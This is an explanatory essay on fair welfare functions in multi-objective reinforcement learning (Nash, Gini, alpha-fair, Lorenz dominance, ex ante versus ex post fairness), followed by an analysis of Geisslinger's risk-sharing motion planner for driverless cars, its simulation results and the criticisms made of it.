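The alpha-fair family links several other welfare functions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *FairDICE* that it is utilitarian at *α* = 0, ranks options as Nash welfare does at *α* = 1, and approaches maximin as *α* grows. At *α* = 2, an extra unit counts four times as much when it goes to someone who has half as much.

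Suppose a delivery company has three plans for serving two districts.

| Plan | Deliveries | Utilitarian | Maximin | Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (14, 2) | 16 | 2 | 6.00 | 5.29 |
| Y | (9, 5) | 14 | 5 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Z | (6, 6) | 12 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The utilitarian score selects X, maximin selects Z, and the other two select Y. Alpha-fair welfare selects X if *α* is below about 0.4, Z if it is above about 3.9, and Y in between. The Gini score selects Y only if the weight on the worse-off district is between 0.625 and 0.75. Setting *α* or the Gini weight means deciding how many deliveries to give up for more equal service.

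### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

Researchers usually expect a fair welfare function to satisfy three principles, which *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) calls efficiency, impartiality and equity. Efficiency means that the score rises when one person gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that swapping two people's returns leaves the score unchanged, which is reasonable only if the two have similar claims. Equity here is the Pigou-Dalton principle from economics, which requires the score to rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. For example, moving two deliveries from the first district to the second turns (9, 5) into (7, 7), so the score must rise.

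The utilitarian score is efficient and impartial, but transfers don't affect it. Maximin is impartial but fails the other two principles. It gives (4, 4) and (4, 100) the same score, and a transfer that turns (1, 5, 9) into (1, 7, 7) doesn't change its score. Leximin and the generalised Gini function satisfy all three principles. So do Nash and alpha-fair welfare with *α* above zero, if every return is positive.

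One argument for Nash welfare is a 1979 proof by Kaneko and Nakamura, cited in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026), that it is the only function satisfying efficiency, impartiality, continuity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last condition means that adding an option can't change how the others rank. The proof assumes that the size of one person's unit of benefit can't be compared with another's, which rules out a simple sum. Anyone who thinks such comparisons are possible, as a doctor does in treating the sicker patient first, can reject that assumption and still accept the axioms.

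### The limits of each function

Maximin would choose (6, 6) over (5.9, 100), and so would leximin, which differs from maximin only when the minimums tie. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) traces maximin to John Rawls and notes that it protects people from extreme deprivation but is insensitive to the distribution above the minimum. If one village is very expensive to reach, a delivery company following maximin might spend nearly its whole budget on that village for a tiny improvement.

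The generalised Gini function avoids this, but its weights depend only on rank. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a delivery to the worse-off district counts twice as much as one to the other, whether the districts receive 5 and 6 deliveries or 5 and 500.

Nash welfare responds to the size of the gap, and changing the units of one person's return doesn't alter how it ranks outcomes. Fan and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that collected gold, gems and swords. An agent trained on a weighted sum tended to neglect swords when the three had equal value, but it collected swords and neglected gems when the researchers raised a sword's value to 50. An agent trained on Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix in both cases.

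However, a single zero makes the Nash score zero, so (0, 0) and (0, 10) tie, and each person has something close to a veto. Ahmed and Ghasemi use the Nash score to learn from many users' preferences because training on the average can be unfair to minorities. But their algorithms have to try each user's favourite option to learn what that user thinks of the alternatives, and the score is zero whenever that favourite is worthless to even one other user.

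Negative numbers are a bigger problem for a score that multiplies returns, since many outcomes in driving and medicine are harms. If two road users suffer harms of 2 and 3, entered as returns of −2 and −3, the score is 6. If both harms doubled, the score would rise to 24, which counts as an improvement.

A designer can subtract each harm from a constant to make the numbers positive, but the choice of constant then affects the ranking. For example, one option might have harms of (1, 7) and another (5, 5). Subtracting them from 10 gives (9, 3) and (5, 5), with products of 27 and 25, so the unequal option ranks higher. Subtracting them from 8 gives (7, 1) and (3, 3), with products of 7 and 9, so the equal option ranks higher. Alpha-fair welfare has the same problem. The generalised Gini function can use harms directly because it only sorts, multiplies and adds.

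### Lorenz dominance

Someone who accepts the three principles can rule out some options without choosing a particular function. They can compare two vectors by sorting each from lowest to highest and taking the running totals. X, with deliveries of (14, 2), becomes (2, 16), because the worse-off district gets 2 and both districts together get 16. One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one.

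Y becomes (5, 14) and Z becomes (6, 12), so none of the three plans dominates another. But a fourth plan of (13, 3), with running totals of (3, 16), would dominate X. Every welfare function that satisfies all three principles would then reject X, although X is still on the Pareto frontier because the first district does best under it. For the generalised Gini function with two people, this follows from rewriting the score as

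*w*₁*v*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*v*₍₂₎ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the running totals. Both coefficients are positive, so higher running totals always give a higher score.

The Lorenz front is the set of options that no other option Lorenz-dominates. It is usually smaller than the Pareto frontier, but it can still include very unequal options. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) points out that (3, 4) does not Lorenz-dominate (8, 0), because (3, 4) totals 7 and (8, 0) totals 8.

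They also add a parameter *λ* that makes the test less strict. The test then compares options by *λ* times the sorted vector plus 1 − *λ* times its running totals. At *λ* = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. As *λ* rises, the test rules out fewer unequal options. For example, (6, 6) rules out (10, 0) only if *λ* is at most 1/3.

### Fairness before and after the coin lands

When chance affects the results, a designer can apply a welfare function *W* before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. The welfare of expected returns, *W*(E[*v*]), averages each person's return and then scores the averages. It measures ex ante fairness, the fairness of what people can expect. Expected welfare, E[*W*(*v*)], scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. It measures ex post fairness, the fairness of what people actually get.

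The earlier choice was between a coin flip for (10, 0) or (0, 10) and a certain (4, 4). With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the coin flip's average returns of (5, 5) score 5, and the certain option scores 4. But after the coin lands, one user has nothing, and either result scores 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.33.

| Option | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) for certain | 3.33 | 3.33 |
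| Coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 3.33 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 5) for certain | 5 | 5 |

The first method therefore selects the coin flip, and the second selects (4, 4). Both methods give the same utilitarian score, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For concave welfare functions, which include all the fair ones here that give a numerical score, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns.

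*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) shows how much fairness in expectation can differ from fairness after the draw. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. In one of the paper's examples, a division that is envy-free in expectation has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free after the draw, while another that is not envy-free in expectation has a 99% chance.

For example, suppose Ann receives a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 and Ben receives nothing. The division is unfair in expectation, but 99% of the time both end up with nothing and neither envies the other. If Ben receives $1 instead, the expected amounts are equal, but one of them always ends up with more. Ben is better off in the second case, so a high chance of an envy-free result isn't always worth having.

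Expected welfare also depends on details that don't matter when outcomes are certain, such as whether the Nash formula takes the root of the product. Suppose each of two users flips a separate fair coin and gets 10 or nothing. Both win a quarter of the time, so the expected product is 100/4 = 25, which is higher than the 16 for a certain (4, 4). With the root, the coins score 10/4 = 2.5 and the certain option scores 4, so the ranking reverses. A designer who maximises expected welfare is therefore choosing an attitude to risk as well as to inequality.

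### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists debated this choice long before fair machine learning. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that every individual and the social planner rank gambles by expected utility, and that the planner respects preferences that everyone shares. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains that these assumptions lead to utilitarianism, because the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem formally and adds an assumption of impartiality, which makes the weights equal.

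In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to maximising expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients with the same need, so giving it to either patient is equally good. For a planner who maximises expected utility, tossing a coin is then as good as giving the drug to the first patient, since the average of two equal values is the same value. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a chance.

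Harsanyi's conclusion depends on the independence axiom, which implies that mixing two equally good options can't produce a better one. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes Harsanyi's 1975 reply that people acting for society must follow "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include the independence axiom. The paper supports the critics' view because, under Harsanyi's assumptions, society can't be more cautious about risk than its members are.

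Diamond's objection also applies to expected welfare, however egalitarian the welfare function. In the table, the coin flip has the same expected welfare as giving everything to the first user, as it would under any impartial welfare function. The welfare of expected returns rewards the coin flip for offering both users a chance, but it also rates the flip the same as a guaranteed (5, 5), even though the flip always leaves one user with nothing. *What is the general Welfare?* makes a similar point about Harsanyi's approach, which treats people equally in advance but doesn't protect anyone from extreme inequality afterwards.

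Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that what matters is whether people would agree once the uncertainty is resolved. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) argues that their objection does not apply when the quantities being combined are measures such as accuracy rather than people's wellbeing. If a policy does badly on one measure by chance, no individual has a complaint on behalf of that measure.

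Some economists have looked for rules that respect both kinds of fairness. The simplest is a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, the coin flip scores 4.17, which puts it above (10, 0) and below a guaranteed (5, 5), as most people would want. The coin flip beats (4, 4) only if the weight on the welfare of expected returns is above 0.4, so the ranking depends on an additional weight that someone has to choose.

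### The dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train fair systems still disagree about which score to maximise. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (2025), Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues argue for expected welfare. In their example, a fleet delivers limited supplies to several types of household, and they think it should be fair on every run as well as on average.

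In one of Chouaki and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, a safe policy always gives two users (10, 10). A risky one gives (0, 20) or (20, 1) with equal chances, averaging (10, 10.5). The Nash score of the averages is 10.2 for the risky policy and 10 for the safe one. But the risky policy's expected Nash score is only 2.2, because half of its outcomes score zero. Maximising expected welfare therefore selects the safe policy, although the risky one is at least as good for both users on average. Chouaki and colleagues accept this loss of Pareto efficiency in the averages and suggest comparing whole probability distributions instead.

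Siddique, Li and colleagues take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). They write that a system must maximise the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is nonlinear and so expected welfare can't guarantee fairness. Nonlinearity explains why the two scores differ, but it doesn't show that fairness concerns average returns. The claim that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness is also too strong, since any level of expected welfare guarantees that the welfare of expected returns is at least as high. The reverse doesn't hold, as the coin flip shows.

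*On the fair division of a random object* (2019) makes the better argument for averages, justifying fairness in expectation by treating the decision as one that someone makes many times. If the same two users face a fresh coin flip on each of two days, half the time they end up with 10 each. With the Gini weights above, the expected welfare of their two-day totals is 8.33, compared with 8 for receiving (4, 4) twice. Over 100 days, the figures are about 487 and 400. Over these longer periods, expected welfare also favours the coin flips, so much of the disagreement is about how long an episode should be.

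Repetition helps only if the same people are affected each time and a good day makes up for a bad one. That is plausible for parcel deliveries, but a pedestrian injured by a car does not benefit when the car protects someone else the next day.

The choice also affects whether a system should randomize its actions. In their June paper, Siddique and colleagues prove that a randomized policy can achieve at least as much welfare of expected returns as the best deterministic policy, and sometimes more. Under expected welfare, choosing at random between two policies can't beat the better of the two, because the mixture's score is an average of their scores.

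### How a system learns to maximise welfare

An agent that aims for fair totals must account for what each user has already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' June paper, the Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other. The first user has already received 10 and the second nothing, and the agent can now give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Judged by future rewards alone, these options score 2 and 5, so the agent would choose (5, 5). But (0, 10) brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, while (5, 5) brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7.

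A policy based only on the current situation can do very badly. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of *n* users chosen at random gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash score is 1. If it can't remember who that was, it guesses right once in *n* times on average, and a wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes the score 0. With ten users, its expected score is 0.1.

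Fan and colleagues solve this by adapting Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. Here each entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a vector with one number per user, and the program also keeps a running total *r*_acc of the rewards so far. Each step of delay multiplies a future reward's value by *γ*, a number slightly below 1. On step *c* of an episode, counting from 0, the program does the following.

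1. It calculates *W*(*r*_acc + *γ*ᶜ*Q*(*s*, *a*)) for every available action and takes the one with the highest score. Occasionally it picks an action at random, to explore.
2. It observes the reward vector *r* and the new state *s*′.
3. It finds the action *a*\* in the new state whose future rewards alone have the highest welfare.
4. It moves the old entry part of the way towards the new evidence: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)], where *η* is the learning rate.
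5. It adds *γ*ᶜ*r* to *r*_acc and moves on to the next step.

The table has to hold vectors because the welfare of a sum isn't the sum of the welfares. Fan and colleagues prove that its entries converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. Step 3 leaves out past rewards, so the table can underestimate what a fair agent could still achieve.

No fast method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum expected Nash welfare in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This is because the problem includes dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently, which is known to be this hard. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier, which gives engineers a practical reason, though not a moral one, to prefer it.

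*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) presents a method that avoids the difficulty when there are few users and the welfare function is smooth. The method rounds past rewards to a grid and computes the best action for every combination of state, rounded rewards and steps remaining. With a fine enough grid, the result is provably close to the best possible. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of users. Over 100 steps with a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of past rewards for two users and 10 billion for five.

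### Tests in simulation

Peng and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers in a 15 × 15 grid and can carry one passenger at a time. The table gives the expected Nash welfare over 100 steps.

| Method | Two queues | Five queues |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Fan and colleagues' Q-learning | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Serving each queue in turn for a fixed time | 6.4 | 0 |
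| Weighted sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum scores zero because the taxi always leaves at least one queue without rides. Taking fixed turns performs poorly with five queues but well with two, where it beat the new method on maximin welfare by 4.1 to 3.0. An exact method would score at least as high as fixed turns, but that guarantee requires a finer grid than the one in the experiment.

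The FairDICE method by Kim and colleagues maximises the welfare of expected returns using only recorded data, which suits settings where trial and error would be dangerous. It adjusts a weight for each objective during training. With Nash welfare, each final weight is one divided by the return on that objective, so objectives with lower returns get more weight.

A weighted sum would not be sufficient even if these weights were known in advance. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, two actions give returns of (1, 4) and (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, for average returns of (1.83, 2.75). With the matching weights, 0.545 and 0.364, both actions score 2, so the weighted sum doesn't determine how often to take each.

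Kim and colleagues measured equality with Jain's index, (Σ*v*ᵢ)²/(*n* Σ*v*ᵢ²), which is 1 when everyone gets the same and 1/*n* when one person gets everything. They trained policies on 300 recorded random walks through a building with three goals. The utilitarian policy mostly went to the nearest goal and had a Jain's index of 0.500. The Nash policy had an index of 0.996, and its total return was only about 5% lower (0.082 against 0.086).

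Jain's index doesn't measure how well off people are. It gives (1, 1) a perfect score but (9, 5) only 0.92. Siddique and colleagues found a related effect in their June experiments with a resource-collecting game. The version of their method that acts partly at random had the highest Gini welfare because it collected more overall, even though its results were less equal by another measure.

Michailidis and colleagues applied Lorenz dominance to a more realistic problem, planning a new public transport line in Xi'an or Amsterdam. They divided Xi'an into 841 square cells and Amsterdam into 1,645. The program draws a line from cell to cell, with up to 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. They sorted the cells into 2 to 10 groups by average house price, and each group's return is the share of its travel demand that the line serves. The demand figures for Xi'an came from the movements of 25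 million mobile phones over a month. Amsterdam had no such data, so they estimated demand there with a formula based on population and distance.

Their program learns a set of policies by imitating the earlier attempts that came closest to the Lorenz front. They compared it with a similar program that uses the Pareto frontier. The main measure was Sen welfare, the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. On a normalised scale, the Lorenz program scored 0.93 in Xi'an with two groups, and the Pareto program scored 0.87. With ten groups, the scores were 0.81 and 0.43.

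Some of this advantage comes from the choice of measure, since Sen welfare rewards the equality that the Lorenz program looks for. The result on hypervolume is stronger, because hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers, which should favour the Pareto program. The Pareto program did better with up to four groups, but with ten it scored 0.00 and the Lorenz program scored 0.46. With so many groups, almost no policy Pareto-dominates another, so the Pareto program ended up with more than sixty policies to learn at once, while the Lorenz program kept fewer than ten.

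A small set of fair policies is less useful to a city that hasn't decided how much each group should count. Michailidis and colleagues also scored each set by how well its best policy did under each of many weightings of the groups. In Amsterdam with three groups, the Pareto program averaged 0.95 on this measure and the Lorenz program averaged 0.70.

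## Sharing risk among road users in a motion planner

A driverless car's motion planner chooses its path and speed, and each choice distributes risk among road users. If the car is travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving left raises the risk to its own passengers and moving right raises the risk to the cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) presents a planner designed to score these risks explicitly. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives more detail and further tests.

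The planner repeats four steps ten times a second.

1. It generates many candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and estimates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It scores the trajectories in the highest level that contains any.
4. It carries out the first tenth of a second of the trajectory with the lowest score, then starts again.

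### Sampling trajectories and estimating risks

To generate trajectories, the planner picks several positions across the road and several speeds that the car could reach two seconds from now. It joins each combination to the car's current position and speed with a smooth curve, so five positions and five speeds give 25 trajectories.

A neural network predicts where each nearby road user will be during those two seconds. For each moment, it gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions. The planner calculates the probability of a collision as the share of that distribution that overlaps with the space the car would occupy, then multiplies it by the expected harm to get the risk. The risks at successive moments mostly concern the same possible collision, so the planner uses the highest one instead of adding them up.

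The planner treats collisions with different road users as independent. If two neighbours pose risks of 0.02 and 0.03 to the car, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.049. The planner uses this combined figure only to check the car against a risk limit. To compare road users, it uses the separate risks from each possible collision, because it can estimate the risk to the car from every neighbour but the risk to each neighbour only from the car. Comparing combined risks would make the car look worse off than everyone else, and a rule favouring equal risks would wrongly protect it by shifting risk onto them.

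### The injury model

The harm score is the probability that a collision would seriously injure someone, meaning an injury of level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. For a road user A who collides with B, the planner first calculates how much the crash would change A's speed:

Δ*v*_A = [*m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B)] × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 14 m/s hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by 13.3 m/s and the car's by only 0.7 m/s. A logistic curve then converts the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

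*H* = 1/(1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, using one curve for people protected by a vehicle and another for pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people, for whom the same change in speed gives a higher harm. For protected people, *c*_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit. In the records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than those on the passenger side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The model treats both sides alike to avoid undervaluing front-seat passengers. It leaves out age, gender and property damage.

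Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But on their harm scale, a serious injury that heals also ranks equal to both, because a crash certain to cause any of the three has a harm of 1.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The lowest level of validity contains trajectories that are physically impossible. Above it are trajectories that would cause a collision if everyone moved as predicted, then those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and finally the valid ones. The planner chooses a trajectory from a lower level only if every higher level is empty.

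In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car follows a slow scooter on a country road with trucks coming the other way. Without a risk limit, the planner overtakes because the time saved outweighs the added risk in its score. With a limit of one in ten million, overtaking is no longer valid, so the car stays behind the scooter. The planner needs no rule about overtaking, but it does need a long enough planning horizon. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it can't properly assess the risk of overtaking before starting the maneuver.

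If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and scores only risk. With a very strict limit, the car therefore still drives, but it minimises risk nearly all the time. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced the total harm from crashes from 15.2 to 12.0, while a stricter limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.7. Geisslinger attributes the smaller reduction to the simulated traffic, which doesn't react, so driving slowly or stopping can cause crashes. The limit had little effect on how the harm was divided among road users.

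### The four terms for risk

For valid trajectories, the score is a weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress. The thesis gives the risk part as

*J*_risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − (*w*_B/*n*)*J*_R,

where *n* is the number of risks being compared, one per person in the examples below, and each *w* is a weight.

| Term | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, *J*_B | The average of all the risks | To keep overall risk low |
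| Equality, *J*_E | The average difference between each pair of risks | To keep risks similar |
| Greatest harm, *J*_M | The highest harm that any possible collision would cause, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1 | To make the worst possible injury less severe |
| Responsibility, *J*_R | The sum of each person's risk times their responsibility, *r* | To give less weight to people who caused the danger |

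The greatest-harm term applies maximin to injuries, regardless of how likely they are. Geisslinger uses three two-person examples to show that none of the first three principles is adequate alone.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total risk | Difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | No risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1B | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 50% chance of harm 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
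| 2A | Certain harm of 1.0 | Certain harm of 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2B | 10% chance of harm 0.1 | No risk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3A | Certain harm of 0.6 | Certain harm of 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3B | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 50% chance of harm 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the first example, minimising total risk selects 1A, which puts one person in great danger to reduce the total by 0.1. In the second, equality selects 2A, an extreme case of levelling down in which both people suffer the greatest possible harm. In the third, minimising the greatest harm selects 3A, which is certain to injure both people.

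The third example is the least convincing, since many people would accept a guaranteed moderate injury to avoid a 50% chance of the worst injury. But the rule would still select 3A if the chances in 3B were only 1%, which is much harder to defend.

Geisslinger concludes that a planner should combine the principles. With equal weights, the combination selects 1B and 2B, but it also selects 3A. If each weight is 1, 3A scores at most 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.25, and 3B scores 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. If *γ* is above 2, the combination would select 3A even if the chances in 3B were 1%. Adding the other principles therefore doesn't reliably correct the principle that ignores probability.

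Equal weights can also make the planner choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose one trajectory gives two people risks of 0.2 and 0, while another gives them 0.2 each, and the greatest harm is the same. The average risk and the difference in risk add up to 0.3 for the first trajectory (0.1 + 0.2) and 0.2 for the second (0.2 + 0), so the planner selects the second. This can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. The weights that Geisslinger later took from a survey (0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm) avoid the problem, at least while nobody is held responsible for the danger.

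### The responsibility discount

The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger. To identify them, the planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking physical limits or traffic rules. If a cyclist could collide with the car only by leaving that area, for example by running a red light, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding the collision. Motor vehicles also get a small responsibility value whatever their drivers do, because their mass makes them dangerous to others.

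The total-risk and responsibility terms add up to

(*w*_B/*n*) × Σ (1 − *r*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ,

where *R*ᵢ is person *i*'s risk. If a cyclist has a responsibility of 0.4, this part of the score counts 60% of the cyclist's risk. At 1, it would ignore the cyclist. Above 1, the score would improve as the cyclist's risk rose, so the planner would have a reason to endanger the cyclist even if nobody else benefited. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore require *r* to be below 1, since they don't want the car to punish anyone.

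This safeguard depends on dividing the responsibility term by *n*, which the 2022 version of the formula doesn't do. With four people, that version gives each person's risk a weight of 1/4 − *r*ᵢ, which is negative for any responsibility above 0.25. The thesis corrects this, but because of the equality term, keeping *r* below 1 is necessary but not sufficient to prevent added risk from improving the score. For example, if two people again have risks of 0.2 and 0, then with the survey weights, raising the second person's risk to 0.2 improves the score if that person's responsibility is above about 0.55.

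Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the discount could discourage pedestrians from relying on driverless cars to stop when they step into the road. This would work only if pedestrians knew about the discount and changed their behaviour. The discount could also penalise people who did nothing wrong. Antti Kauppinen distinguishes a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker, but a car's sensors may not be able to tell them apart. Similarly, a driver who appears to be breaking a rule may be swerving around something that the car can't detect. Neither the paper nor the thesis sets values of *r* for different violations.

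### Tests in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The selfish planner is a relevant comparison because European Union rules from 2022 prohibit a fully automated vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside.

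The comparison used the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group. Vulnerable road users faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risks were similar. The simulated crashes gave weaker evidence, because there were few of them and the two planners caused similar harm to people outside the car.

The thesis repeated the test with the survey weights and also tried each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all crashes.

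| Planner | The car's occupants | Vulnerable road users | Other people outside the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91. It increased harm to the car's occupants by 0.51 and to other people outside the car, mainly those in other vehicles, by 1.07. About two-thirds of the added harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car.

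Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the full combination, and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore seems to come from counting everyone's risk rather than from the additional principles. The difference of 0.08 for vulnerable road users is less than a tenth of one expected serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, so it could easily be due to chance. Minimising the greatest harm alone caused nearly as much harm as ignoring risk.

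Neither test included the responsibility term. The other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't avoid the car, so the car was always responsible for preventing a collision.

### The criticism by Kirchmair and Paulo

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

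Geisslinger and colleagues trace the greatest-harm term to John Rawls, which makes it a good test of the first objection. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought they should make the worst position as good as possible, partly because they would have no basis for estimating probabilities. The planner does estimate probabilities, but this term leaves them out. Rawls also intended the principle for a society's basic institutions, and wrote in 1974 that it was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

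The term doesn't reliably protect the person who is worst off. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4, while a cyclist has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9. The pedestrian is in far more danger, but the term depends only on the cyclist. Minimising the highest individual risk would be closer to Rawls's concern for the worst off, and it would select 3B in the third example.

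A better argument for the term than its link to Rawls is that it ignores collision probabilities, so errors in them don't affect it. Geisslinger notes that the planner can underestimate these probabilities because some of the positions it predicts for other vehicles are off the road. However, such errors are a reason to add a margin to the estimates, and the test results give little reason to think that ignoring the probabilities works well.

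Geisslinger accepts that the principles can conflict and treats this as a reason to combine them. But in a weighted sum, the outcome of each conflict depends on the weights, and the principles don't determine what the weights should be.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. The thesis, submitted two months after the critique, concedes that ignoring probability can lead to poor choices, and presents the planner as a first suggestion that improves on existing methods. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book about moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) quotes the book's view that the public has to decide whom the cars should save. Geisslinger and colleagues would rather avoid such decisions by treating dilemmas as extreme cases of sharing risk.

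### Risk from each road user's perspective

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead object that existing planners estimate risk only from the driverless car's point of view. Suppose one overtakes a slower vehicle through its driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The car's software may have good evidence that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver, who didn't know the car was there, may feel in serious danger.

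They also say, incorrectly, that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. Its injury model calculates harm separately for each person. However, the planner does use a single estimate of the collision probability for both sides, which doesn't account for how well others can predict what the car will do.

The planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues calculates two risks for each pair of road users. The first depends on the car's uncertainty about the other road user's movements, and the second on the other road user's uncertainty about the car's movements. An "egoistic" version of the planner minimises the first risk, an "altruistic" version minimises the second, and a "collective" version minimises their average. All three also try to keep the car on its route and near its target speed.

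Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the egoistic, collective and altruistic versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from an American highway. No established model describes how well other people can predict a driverless car, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it greatly endangered the car.

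The planner's behaviour depended on how predictable the car was to others. In one merge, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This version didn't slow the car much. At the T-junctions, the car travelled about 52 metres on average, almost the same as with the egoistic version, compared with 46 to 51 metres with the altruistic version.

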